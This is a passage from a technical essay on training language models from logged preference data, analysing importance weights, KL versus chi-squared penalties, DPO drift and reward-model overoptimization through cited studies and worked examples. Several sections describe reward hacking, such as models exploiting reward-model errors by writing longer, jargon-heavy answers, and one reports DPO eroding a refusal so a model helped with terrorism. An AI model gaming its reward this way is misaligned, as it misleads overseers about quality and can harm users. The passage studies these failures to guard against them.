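The method requires overlap, a condition Lin and colleagues describe as "unlikely to be binding". Whether that is true depends on what $\pi_0$ means. In the simplest case, an experimenter draws texts at random from a fixed collection of n texts, so each text in the collection has a propensity of 1/n and every other text has a propensity of zero. A language model can write an unlimited number of texts outside the collection, so overlap fails for almost any model worth training.

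With propensities of 1/n and one rating per text, the objective reduces to $\sum_i\pi(y_i)\,r_i$. Any text outside the collection counts as zero. If ratings are positive, the best model under this objective always outputs the highest-rated text in the collection. Without prompts, the estimate can't exceed the highest rating, because the probabilities of all the texts sum to at most 1.

Lin and colleagues instead estimate the propensities with a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on the texts. Its softmax gives every text a positive probability, so overlap formally holds. This is a reasonable answer if the collection is a sample from a wider population of writing and the fine-tuned model describes that population well. But overlap still fails in practice, because readers rated only the texts in the collection.

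Estimated propensities also bring back impossible values. Without safeguards, the objective is highest when the model puts all its probability on the text with the largest ratio of rating to propensity. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, one extra token multiplies that ratio by 1.65, while raising a rating from 4 to 5 multiplies it by only 1.25. The objective would therefore favour long or unusual texts over good ones. Clipping, early stopping or a penalty for moving away from the starting model can prevent this, but the result then depends on those safeguards as well as on the causal argument.

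Lin and colleagues compared models' texts by win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. They found both methods effective and DR-CPO robust under difficult confounding. Win rates on newly written texts are much better evidence than a high value of the training objective, which propensity overfitting can inflate. Like the BLEU gains for translation, the win rates show that training helped, but not that the weighted estimates were accurate.

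Most preference data consist of pairs, which need different treatment from ratings. Le, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that DPO learns biases from topic, style and users' aims, and they adapt it to correct for this confounding. DPO avoids two of the problems with ratings. It compares answers to the same prompt, so a hard prompt doesn't count against its answers, and its loss doesn't require choosing a zero point. But a model can reduce that loss by making both logged answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor, and the log contains no feedback on what the model writes instead.

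## What does an extreme weight say about what training has found?

An extreme importance weight usually shows how strongly training changed the probability of an answer. If training maximised a reward minus a KL penalty and reached the optimum, the weight exactly reflects how the answer's reward compares with that of its alternatives, and a large weight means the answer's reward is far higher. People may or may not agree that the answer is better, and a large weight can also have causes unrelated to quality.

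### From rewards to weights

Fix one prompt, and let $\hat r(y)$ be the reward model's score for answer $y$. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference model, the frozen copy from which the KL penalty measures distance, and assume for now that it also wrote the log. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\hat r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

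To find the optimum, define a candidate model

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the score gives $\hat r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute that into the objective, it becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term is the same for every model, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π*. The best model therefore multiplies each old probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Its log-weights are

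$$\log w(y)=\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z.$$

DPO uses this identity in reverse, treating β log w as the answer's implicit reward. This reward equals the score up to a constant, β log Z, that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt but not when the prompts differ, so an answer with a larger weight than an answer to another prompt isn't necessarily better.

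At β = 0.1, a 1-point gap between two scores multiplies their probability ratio by e^10, or about 22,000. Suppose the reference model gives a rare answer once in 10,000 attempts and its usual answer otherwise, and the rare answer scores 1 point higher. After training, the rare answer makes up 69% of the output. Its weight is about 6,900 and the usual answer's is 0.31, a ratio of about 22,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives the KL divergence of such an optimum as the average score divided by β, minus log Z, which is 5.7 nats here.

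A gap of 1 point is a modest preference, with a predicted 73% chance that people choose the better answer. With the penalty strength of 0.005 that Wang, Du and colleagues used, the same 22,000-fold change requires a gap of only 0.05 points, which corresponds to a predicted 51% chance. A weight can therefore be extreme because the answer is much better or because the penalty is weak.

A single answer's weight also gives a lower limit on its score. Because the exponential function is convex, log Z is at least the reference model's average score divided by β, so an answer with weight w must score at least β log w above that average. At β = 0.1, an answer with a weight of 22,000 must score at least 1 point above the average.

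### When the formula does not apply

If the reference model and the logging model $\pi_0$ differ, the log-weight has an extra term:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}-\log Z+\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Suppose the reference model was 1,000 times as likely as the logging model to write some answer. The answer then has a log-weight of 6.9 before training starts, which at β = 0.1 could be mistaken for 0.69 points of reward. Such mismatches between the reference and logging models are common. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the example of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with answers from many models, including GPT-4. Developers who train a smaller model on it can't obtain GPT-4's probabilities. They can still compute the implicit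 reward, which uses the reference model instead of the logging models, but they can't use it to judge how well the log covers an answer.

The formula also describes only the optimum. In their survey of preference training, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that DPO enforces the KL constraint at its optimal solution but not during training. They add that the implicit reward is undefined where the reference probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small, which is where extreme weights occur.

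Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain how DPO can drift. Near the reference model, its loss contains a penalty on the squared difference between the two answers' log-weights. The penalty's gradient matches that of the KL divergence if the answers come from the model in training. With logged answers, the two gradients stop matching as the model moves away from the reference, and the penalty begins to lower the probability of both answers in a pair. The lost probability goes to answers outside the log. In an example with four possible answers, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction at large β and sometimes in opposing directions at small β.

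An answer can therefore gain a large weight even if no rating favoured it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from earlier work in which training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In another, DPO made refusals less likely, and Gemma 2B complied with a request for help with terrorism that it had previously refused.

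Other training methods give weights a different meaning. Many developers sample answers, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses the exact version of this method, which, when applied to whole answers, gives each answer a weight equal to its success rate divided by the old model's overall success rate. If the old model succeeds 10% of the time, no weight can exceed 10, and only answers that always succeed have that weight. The relative improvement in the success rate equals the chi-squared divergence of the new model from the old one. For example, if a tenth of the old model's answers always succeed and the rest always fail, the success rate rises from 10% to 100%, a relative improvement of 9, and the divergence is 0.1 × 10² − 1 = 9. A weight of 22,000 after one round of this method would indicate an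 error, unless the old model almost never succeeded.

### Five explanations and how to test them

| Explanation for a large weight | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong propensity | Recompute the logging probability and break the log-weight down by token | The weight shrinks or disappears |
| One lucky or mistaken rating | Retrain without that record | The weight falls sharply |
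| Length or style | Compare answers of equal length and format | The preference disappears |
| Error in the reward model | Collect fresh ratings of the highest-weight answers | People like them less than predicted |
| Real improvement | Collect the same fresh ratings | People like them about as much as predicted |

Propensities are the easiest to check, because the log-weight can be broken down by token. A wrong temperature or a difference in software usually adds a little at many tokens, while a wrong system prompt may add most near the start. If one token contributes 6 nats out of 10, the developer can read the text at that point and see whether the model made a different decision there or the two programs split the text into tokens differently. Small contributions at many tokens don't prove an error, because a real change of style can produce the same pattern.

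A single rating can have a large effect. Suppose people preferred answer A to answer B in 3 of 4 comparisons. The score gap that best fits this is log 3, or about 1.1 points. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 3^10, or 59,049. If one of the three had chosen B, the result would be a tie and the ratio wouldn't change. Most long answers appear in a log only once, and with only one comparison, no finite gap fits best, so DPO can keep widening the gap for as long as training continues.

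In their theoretical analysis, Barla and colleagues reduce this effect by adding 2 to the number of comparisons without adding any wins. Three wins in 4 then count as 3 in 6, which gives a gap of zero, while 30 in 40 count as 30 in 42, which gives a gap of 0.92. They also divide the log into separate parts and train a model on each. With these models, a developer doesn't have to retrain once for every suspicious record. If an answer has a weight of 20,000 under the model whose data include one comparison, but about 1 under the others, the weight probably depends on that comparison. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence, because they can all learn a mistake that appears throughout the log.

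A longer answer can have a higher weight even if its quality per token is the same. At a drift of 0.05 nats per token and β = 0.1, a 200-token answer has an implicit reward of 1 and an 800-token answer has one of 4. To test for this, raters can compare high-weight answers with old answers of similar length, or with shortened versions of the same text. If they no longer prefer the high-weight answers, length explains the preference, although people may still have good reasons to want longer answers. Chen and colleagues report win rates adjusted for length and caution that a higher adjusted rate shows better judged performance, not that answers became shorter.

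Held-out logs can help a developer check moderate weights. For each held-out pair, the difference in log-weights times β predicts how often people should choose the first answer, which the developer can compare with the actual choices. The model must not have trained on these pairs, since propensity overfitting distorts the weights of its training answers. But held-out logs almost never contain extreme weights. With correct propensities, the chance that a logged answer has a weight above c is at most 1/c, so among 10,000 held-out answers, the expected number with a weight above 22,000 is less than 0.5. Barla and colleagues also found that stopping DPO at the lowest held-out loss gave a worse model than stopping at another point.

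Only new ratings can separate a real improvement from an error in the reward model. At β = 0.1, an answer with a weight of 22,000 should beat an ordinary answer from the reference model at least about 73% of the time, if the ordinary answers' scores are close to their average. With 100 blind comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a result near 50% would contradict the reward model. Some shortfall is normal even with a good reward model, because choosing the answers with the highest weights also selects the ones it overrates most. Judging the new model as a whole therefore also requires rating a random sample of its answers.

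### Rare answers barely affect KL

A developer might hope to avoid extreme weights by keeping the KL divergence small. This doesn't work for rare answers, because KL counts the logarithm of each weight in proportion to how often the new model gives the answer. If training moves a small probability α to an answer that had a much smaller probability δ, the divergences are approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{\delta}-\alpha,\qquad \chi^2\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{\delta}.$$

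If an answer has a reference probability of e^−50 and the new model gives it once in 1,000 attempts, its weight is about 5 × 10^18. The chi-squared divergence is about 5 × 10^15, but the KL divergence is only 0.04 nats. By the exp(KL) rule, a log of a single answer would be enough. That is nearly right for an average of ratings between 0 and 1, since the rare answer can change the average by at most 0.001. The rule is misleading if the answer is dangerous or its reward has no upper limit.

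Russo compares how much probability a new model can give a rare action when its divergence from a reference model is limited. Let δ be the action's probability under the reference model. As δ falls, the maximum probability shrinks only like 1/log(1/δ) under a KL limit, but like √δ under a chi-squared limit. With a limit of 0.1 and δ = e^−50, the new model could take the action 0.23% of the time under KL but only about 4 times in a trillion under chi-squared.

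### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this weakness of KL can make the penalty useless. They write the predicted reward as the true quality plus an error, and ask how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reference model's predicted rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some model reaches the target within the limit.

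The proof moves a little probability to answers with enormous rewards. Suppose true quality is unrelated to the error, and the error exceeds x with probability x^−3 for x above 1. Then raise the probability of an error above t to 10/t, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged.

| Threshold t | Old probability of exceeding t | New probability | Weight | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Gain in predicted reward |
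|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 10^−2 | 10^7 | 0.15 | 10^5 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 10^−15 | 10^−4 | 10^11 | 0.002 | 10^7 | 15 |
| 10 million | 10^−21 | 10^−6 | 10^15 | 0.00003 | 10^9 | 15 |

The gain in predicted reward stays at 15 while the KL divergence approaches zero. If the new probability falls more slowly than 1/t, for example as t^−0.8, the gain grows without limit and the KL divergence still approaches zero. True quality doesn't improve in either case, because the answers with huge errors are of average quality. The sum Z in the earlier formula is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no optimum.

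When errors have light tails, the KL divergence limits how much the average error can rise. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of K nats can raise the average by at most √(2K), which is 0.55 at 0.15 nats and 0.008 at 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

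Independence between error and true quality is a strong assumption. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true quality, but only answers of middling quality have any error. Selecting for very high predicted reward then mostly finds overrated middling answers. They suggest that such dependence explains why other researchers have measured overoptimization with reward models whose scores look light-tailed.

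Their own tests found no clear sign of heavy tails. The Starling 7B reward model's scores for 16,000 answers by Llama 7B chat looked approximately normal, though its scores for 30,000 random token sequences were harder to classify. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but had a log-probability of about −1,340. Giving it 1% of the output would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.019. Moving a little probability to a rare answer raises the penalised objective only if the answer's score advantage exceeds roughly β times its log-weight. Here, that would require β below about 0.0014.

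The theorem also proves only that harmful models with low KL exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. Bounding the reward rules out unlimited gains but can distort the objective when large differences are real, as with a trading system's profits.

### Penalising the weights themselves

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the new model's average weight minus 1, so a penalty on it penalizes the weight itself instead of its logarithm. This protects against heavy tails because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in average predicted reward is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the reference model's rewards. In the heavy-tailed example the variance is 0.75, so a gain of 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. Tails heavy enough to make the variance infinite would remove this protection.

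Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build a training method on this idea, chi-squared preference optimization. It replaces log w in the DPO loss with w + log w, and limits the resulting difference between the two answers in a pair. At the optimum,

$$w(y)+\log w(y)=\frac{\hat r(y)-c}{\beta},$$

where c is a constant for the prompt. For large weights the first term dominates, so the weight rises in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards span a range R, the largest weight is about 1 + R/β, compared with as much as e^(R/β) under KL. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are 11 and 22,000.

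The main argument for chi-squared concerns errors in the reward model. Tang and colleagues prove that its average error on the new model's answers is at most

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\times\;\text{(root mean square error on the reward model's training distribution)}.$$

If the training error is 0.1 and the chi-squared divergence is 99, the average error can be as large as 1. KL alone cannot give a similar bound. Suppose the reward model overrates the e^−50 answer by 1,000 and is right about all others. Its root mean square error on the reference model's answers is about 10^−8, its average error on the new model's answers is 1, and the KL divergence is 0.04 nats. The chi-squared bound gives the correct value of 1. Tang and colleagues' version also covers changes in the prompts, by multiplying the factor for answers by a second factor for prompts.

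Huang and colleagues show the practical effect with an example that has four possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives a decent answer (true reward 0.5) 50% of the time, a good answer (reward 1) 0.5% of the time, a bad answer (reward 0) 0.5% of the time, and a different bad answer (reward 0) 49% of the time. About 13% of the time, a log of 100 pairs contains neither of the two rare answers, so the data can't show which of them is good. If the reward model then swaps their rewards, the optima at β = 0.1 are as follows.

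| Penalty | Decent answer | Rare bad answer | Weight of rare bad answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 50% | 0.5% | 1 | 0.26 |
| KL | 40% | 60% | 119 | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 93% | 3% | 6 | 0.47 |

With the KL penalty, both logged answers lose probability to one that nobody rated, so the weight of 119 reflects a guess. A stronger KL penalty helps. At β = 0.2, the model gives the decent answer 83% of the time, and the true average is 0.42. Huang and colleagues prove with a more elaborate example that no choice of β gives DPO the same guarantee as their method. The number of comparisons their method needs to match a given model depends on how well the log covers that model, while the number DPO needs can depend on the worst-covered model that training could produce.

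They tested the method by training a Pythia model of about a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, chi-squared | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

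The new method is much less sensitive to long training and a small β, but with the standard settings in the first row, the difference between the two methods is within the noise. The new method also kept the model closer to the reference in KL at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall. A comparison at equal KL would be fairer. Huang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

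### Objections and newer evidence

A cap on weights also limits real improvements. At β = 0.1 and R = 1, the trained model can give any set of answers at most about 11 times its original probability. If the reference model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, the trained model can do so at most about once in 90,000, however high the reward. Both this cap and the earlier limit of 10 on any weight allow much smaller changes than many training runs produce. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* similarly objects that divergence penalties in general need a reasonably good reference model or reward function, because otherwise a strong penalty preserves poor behaviour and a weak one lets the model exploit errors in the reward function.

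The cap is more attractive for choosing among samples at run time. A developer can draw answers from the reference model and accept each with a probability proportional to its target weight, but the number of draws needed grows with the largest weight. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), that number is on the order of R/β with a chi-squared penalty but can be as high as e^(R/β) with a KL penalty.

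Barla and colleagues mainly object that the guarantee assumes the reference model generated the answers in the log. Their alternative, PEPO, needs no logging probabilities. It trains several models on separate parts of the log and gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any of them assigns, after an adjustment for each prompt, so an answer needs support from every model. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, where the assumption fails, and measured win rates against the starting model, using each method's best stopping point.

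| Starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO plus imitation of example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These results favour combining models, but they don't show that the mismatch between logging and reference models caused the whole gap, because an ensemble might help even without a mismatch. Barla and colleagues did find, in a small synthetic problem, that the gap narrowed when the reference model wrote the data. PEPO's guarantee covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and answers, and it weakens as the list grows. Generation with PEPO is also slower than with a single model.

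These experiments compare training methods and do not test whether KL or chi-squared divergence better predicts overoptimization. Such a test would measure both divergences over many runs, collect fresh human ratings and check which divergence better predicts the point where quality starts to fall. Chi-squared has the stronger theoretical case, but its bound covers the worst possible error. For a normally distributed log-weight with a KL divergence of 10 nats, the bound allows the reward model's error to grow 22,000-fold, which is too loose to be useful as a forecast. KL is easier to estimate, but a KL limit does not guarantee coverage, so Chen and colleagues assume coverage separately in their theory. A developer who monitors KL should therefore also record the largest log-weights among fresh answers and send the answers with those weights to raters.

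## Can a reward model fill the gaps in the log?

A reward model returns a score for any prompt and any text, including answers that have no ratings in the log. The score alone doesn't show whether the training data contained anything similar. In the example with answers A, B and C, the reward model predicted 0.9 for C. A developer can check its predictions for A and B against the log, but not its prediction for C, because nobody had rated that answer.

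The score for C is an extrapolation. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to fit A and B, and the same parameters determine the score for C. This can work well, since a model that has learned to penalise factual errors in logged answers may also penalise them in a new kind of answer. But accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't measure how well the reward model scores new kinds of answers, because the logging model wrote those pairs too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, defines the reward-model generalization gap as the mismatch between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the answers of the model it is used to train. Training that model more strongly moves its answers further from the rated ones, so the gap can grow even though the reward model stays the same.

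### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled the data for a proxy reward model, and the researchers then optimised language models against the proxy while recording both scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it follows the curve

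$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. The peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and the whole gain has disappeared by $d=e^{a/b}$, which is 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak is at 10 nats, the model keeps 92% of its maximum gain at 20 nats, 61% at 40 nats and none at 74. Going somewhat too far therefore costs little.

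Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but reached their peak at about the same KL. At a given KL, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. This suggests the penalty helped only by keeping the model closer to its starting point.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a consistent pattern across training methods and model sizes. *Better Call Reward* (2026) measured an especially fast decline in a model trained to answer legal questions.

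| Training step | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

After training, accuracy on 320 held-out examples was 43 percentage points lower. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

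The KL figures are probably averages per token. If 0.0073 nats were the divergence of whole answers, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy since the start of training to about 6 points. The proxy's correlation with correctness stayed near zero throughout, so this reward seems to have been poor from the beginning instead of becoming unreliable with distance.

Better reward models can postpone the decline. *APLOT* (2025) trains a reward model with a margin that adapts to each pair, then uses it for best-of-N selection on 300 prompts unlike those in its training data. The gold score rose steadily over the whole range of N. However, best-of-N reaches only small divergences (about 4.5 nats at N = 256), so this result doesn't show how the reward model would perform at the tens of nats that reinforcement learning can reach. Aouad and colleagues point out that earlier researchers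 often took the proxy as given, without asking how much divergence its preference data can support.

### Combinations of features

Almost every long answer is new, so a reward model can't rely on finding the exact same text in the log. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe a weaker condition called latent positivity. They assume that a text affects people's ratings only through a limited set of features, such as truthfulness, tone and length. Latent positivity requires every combination of these features, across the prompt and both answers, to have a non-zero chance of appearing in the log. If it holds, and nothing unrecorded affects both what people see and what they prefer, people's choices between logged pairs predict their choices between new texts with the same features.

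Suppose every long answer in a log is correct and every short one is wrong. A reward model that gives 1 point for correctness and nothing for length fits this log perfectly, and so does one that gives 1 point for length and nothing for correctness. The two models' scores differ by a point on answers that are long and wrong, which the log doesn't contain even though it has many long answers and many wrong ones.

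Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, whose answers have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions, to test the effect of correlated features. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction score, and used it to label pairs of answers. They trained the reward models on the texts and labels, without the scores. The training sets differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated. One test set had the same correlation as the training data, and the other had a negative correlation.

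| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on data like the training set would see accuracy fall by 1.7 points from the top row to the bottom. On answers that break the pattern, accuracy falls by 6.7 points, to not much better than guessing. The third row is the most realistic, since the correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63. The correlation doesn't explain all of the difference between the two columns, which are 4.8 points apart even with no correlation in training.

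Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a near-violation of positivity rather than a full one, because every combination can still occur and unlimited data would separate the two features. For example, an analyst who knew both scores and estimated their weights with a linear regression would need about 5.3 times as many examples at a correlation of 0.9 as at zero correlation to reach the same precision.

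In another experiment, some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the two groups wrote different kinds of prompts. When the training data contained only each group's judgements on its own kind of prompt, three reward model designs all scored just below 55% at predicting how a group would judge the other kind. Designs that separate the features of the text from the rater's objective did better once the data included some mixed cases.

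Latent positivity is hard to use mainly because nobody has a complete list of the features that matter. A reward model has to learn them from the log, and it can learn to reward length or formatting instead of quality. A developer can check the log only for the combinations of features they have thought of.

### Why more old answers may not help

Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model fitted to the logging model's answers can stay wrong about the new model's answers however large the log becomes. They assume that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. Training then finds the parameters that best fit the logging model's answers. A larger log makes the estimate of those parameters more precise, but different parameters generally fit the new model's answers best.

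A reward model fitted to the log can badly overrate answers outside it. Suppose an answer of length $x$ has quality $2x-x^2$, which rises until $x=1$ and then falls to 0 at $x=2$. The logged answers have lengths spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model can only represent straight lines. With unlimited data, the least-squares fit is about $x+0.17$. Longer answers always score higher on this line, so training on its scores encourages the language model to keep writing longer answers. At $x=2$ the reward model predicts a quality of 2.17, but the true quality is 0.

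Suppose training has moved the new model's answers to lengths between 0.8 and 1. Fitting the line only to logged answers of those lengths gives $0.2x+0.81$, which correctly shows that extra length no longer adds much. At $x=1.2$, just outside the log, this line predicts 1.05, while the true quality is 0.96 and the original line predicts 1.37. But at $x=2$ it still predicts 1.21. Reweighting improves the fit where the log has data and the extrapolation nearby, but no weighting of these answers can show that quality eventually falls to 0.

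Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, applies this idea to preference pairs. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\,w(x,y^+)\,w(x,y^-)\,\log\sigma\bigl(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)\bigr),$$

where σ is the logistic function. With overlap, the average of this loss over the log equals, in expectation, the ordinary loss on pairs from the new model.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reweighted reward model approaches the best one for the new model's answers as the log grows. Their error bound is proportional to the largest weight a pair can have. With their 278,496 pairs and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once that weight reaches about 194 (a log weight of 5.3 nats). It therefore gives no guarantee at the distances in their experiments.

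The argument is also weaker for flexible reward models. If the reward model could represent human judgement exactly and overlap held, the same parameters would be best for old and new answers, and training on unlimited data would recover them. A flexible reward model trained on a finite log can still extrapolate badly, but because of too little data rather than misspecification.

A toy experiment supports the theory. It used points in a plane as answers, a true reward with many peaks, and a reward model with only four hidden units. Ordinary training first raised the policy's true reward and then lowered it. Retraining the reward model with the raw importance weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

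In the language model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the data and evaluated the results. The table shows how often it scored the trained model's answer higher than a reference answer.

| Model and task | PPO or GRPO | DPO | Corrected method, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
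| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected method. The other rows each come from one seed, and the gains in chat are small enough that they may be partly due to chance. In a separate test on summaries, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

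### How much does the reweighting contribute?

The weights account for only part of these gains. After each round, Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with weights, make the latest language model the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset the optimiser and the value network, which predicts the reward PPO should expect. They tested some of these changes separately on summaries with Pythia 1B and a single seed.

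| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produces 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained over three rounds. The other 4.2 points include the effects of retraining, resets and chance. A weaker penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement, because PPO with a tuned penalty strength still did worse than the full method.

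The weights are almost uniform because the language model experiments raise them to the power of 0.001. The main experiments also use relative weights, with 10% of the new model in the mixture, which cap a pair's ratio at 10 before it is raised to that power and 1.002 afterwards. Weights can fall slightly further for pairs that have become less likely, but even a pair 100 nats less likely than before keeps a weight of about 0.9.

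The appendix reports results for other powers, again with one run each. Without the mixture, the win rate was 74.3% at a power of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. A pair that has become 30 nats less likely gets a weight of 0.41 at a power of 0.03, compared with 0.97 at 0.001, so the weights differ substantially at the higher power, but the results are no better.

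Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a power of 0.001 approximates the geometric mean of the token ratios for their 106-token chat answers. But a pair of these answers has 212 tokens, so the geometric mean would require a power of about 0.005. Their weights are therefore almost five times weaker on the log scale than the geometric mean.

In theory, the reward model should be retrained after every update, but retraining less often worked better. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the value network's inaccuracy after each reset. They did not test the same retraining with every importance weight set to 1. Such a run might do just as well, because a newly trained reward model may not share the errors that the language model has learned to exploit. The language model results are therefore good evidence that the whole procedure works, but very weak evidence that importance weighting helps.

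### Training without a separate reward model

DPO trains directly on the logged pairs, but it still extrapolates, because its implicit reward is defined for every text the model can write. Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare the coverage DPO needs with the coverage needed by online methods such as PPO, which sample new answers during training. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that online methods usually score these answers with a reward model fitted to the old labels, rather than with new human feedback.

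Song and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the log. Global coverage means that a single constant C satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every possible model π and every answer. Because π could be a model that always gives one particular answer, C must be at least 1 divided by the smallest reference probability, which makes it enormous for long texts. Local coverage requires the bound only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference, so its constant is never larger and can be much smaller.

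DPO's shortfall from the best model is provably at most proportional to C times the root mean square error of its implicit reward on logged answers. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Online training with a KL penalty needs only local coverage if the reward model's scores are bounded. If the scores lie between −R and R and the penalty strength is β, the trained model stays within 2R/β nats of the reference.

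That limit can still be large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1 it is 20 nats, which allows a weight of about e^40 for an answer that the new model gives half the time. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the local constant is reasonably small. Their theorem explains why online training can be safer than DPO, but it doesn't show that the reward model is accurate 20 nats from the log.

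The reason for the difference is visible with three answers. Suppose the reference model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. People prefer A to B 75% of the time, and β = 1. The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio of A's probability to B's has changed, and it is lowest when A is three times as likely as B. All these models have exactly the same loss:

| A | B | C | KL from the reference model |
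|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 nats |
| 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 | infinite |
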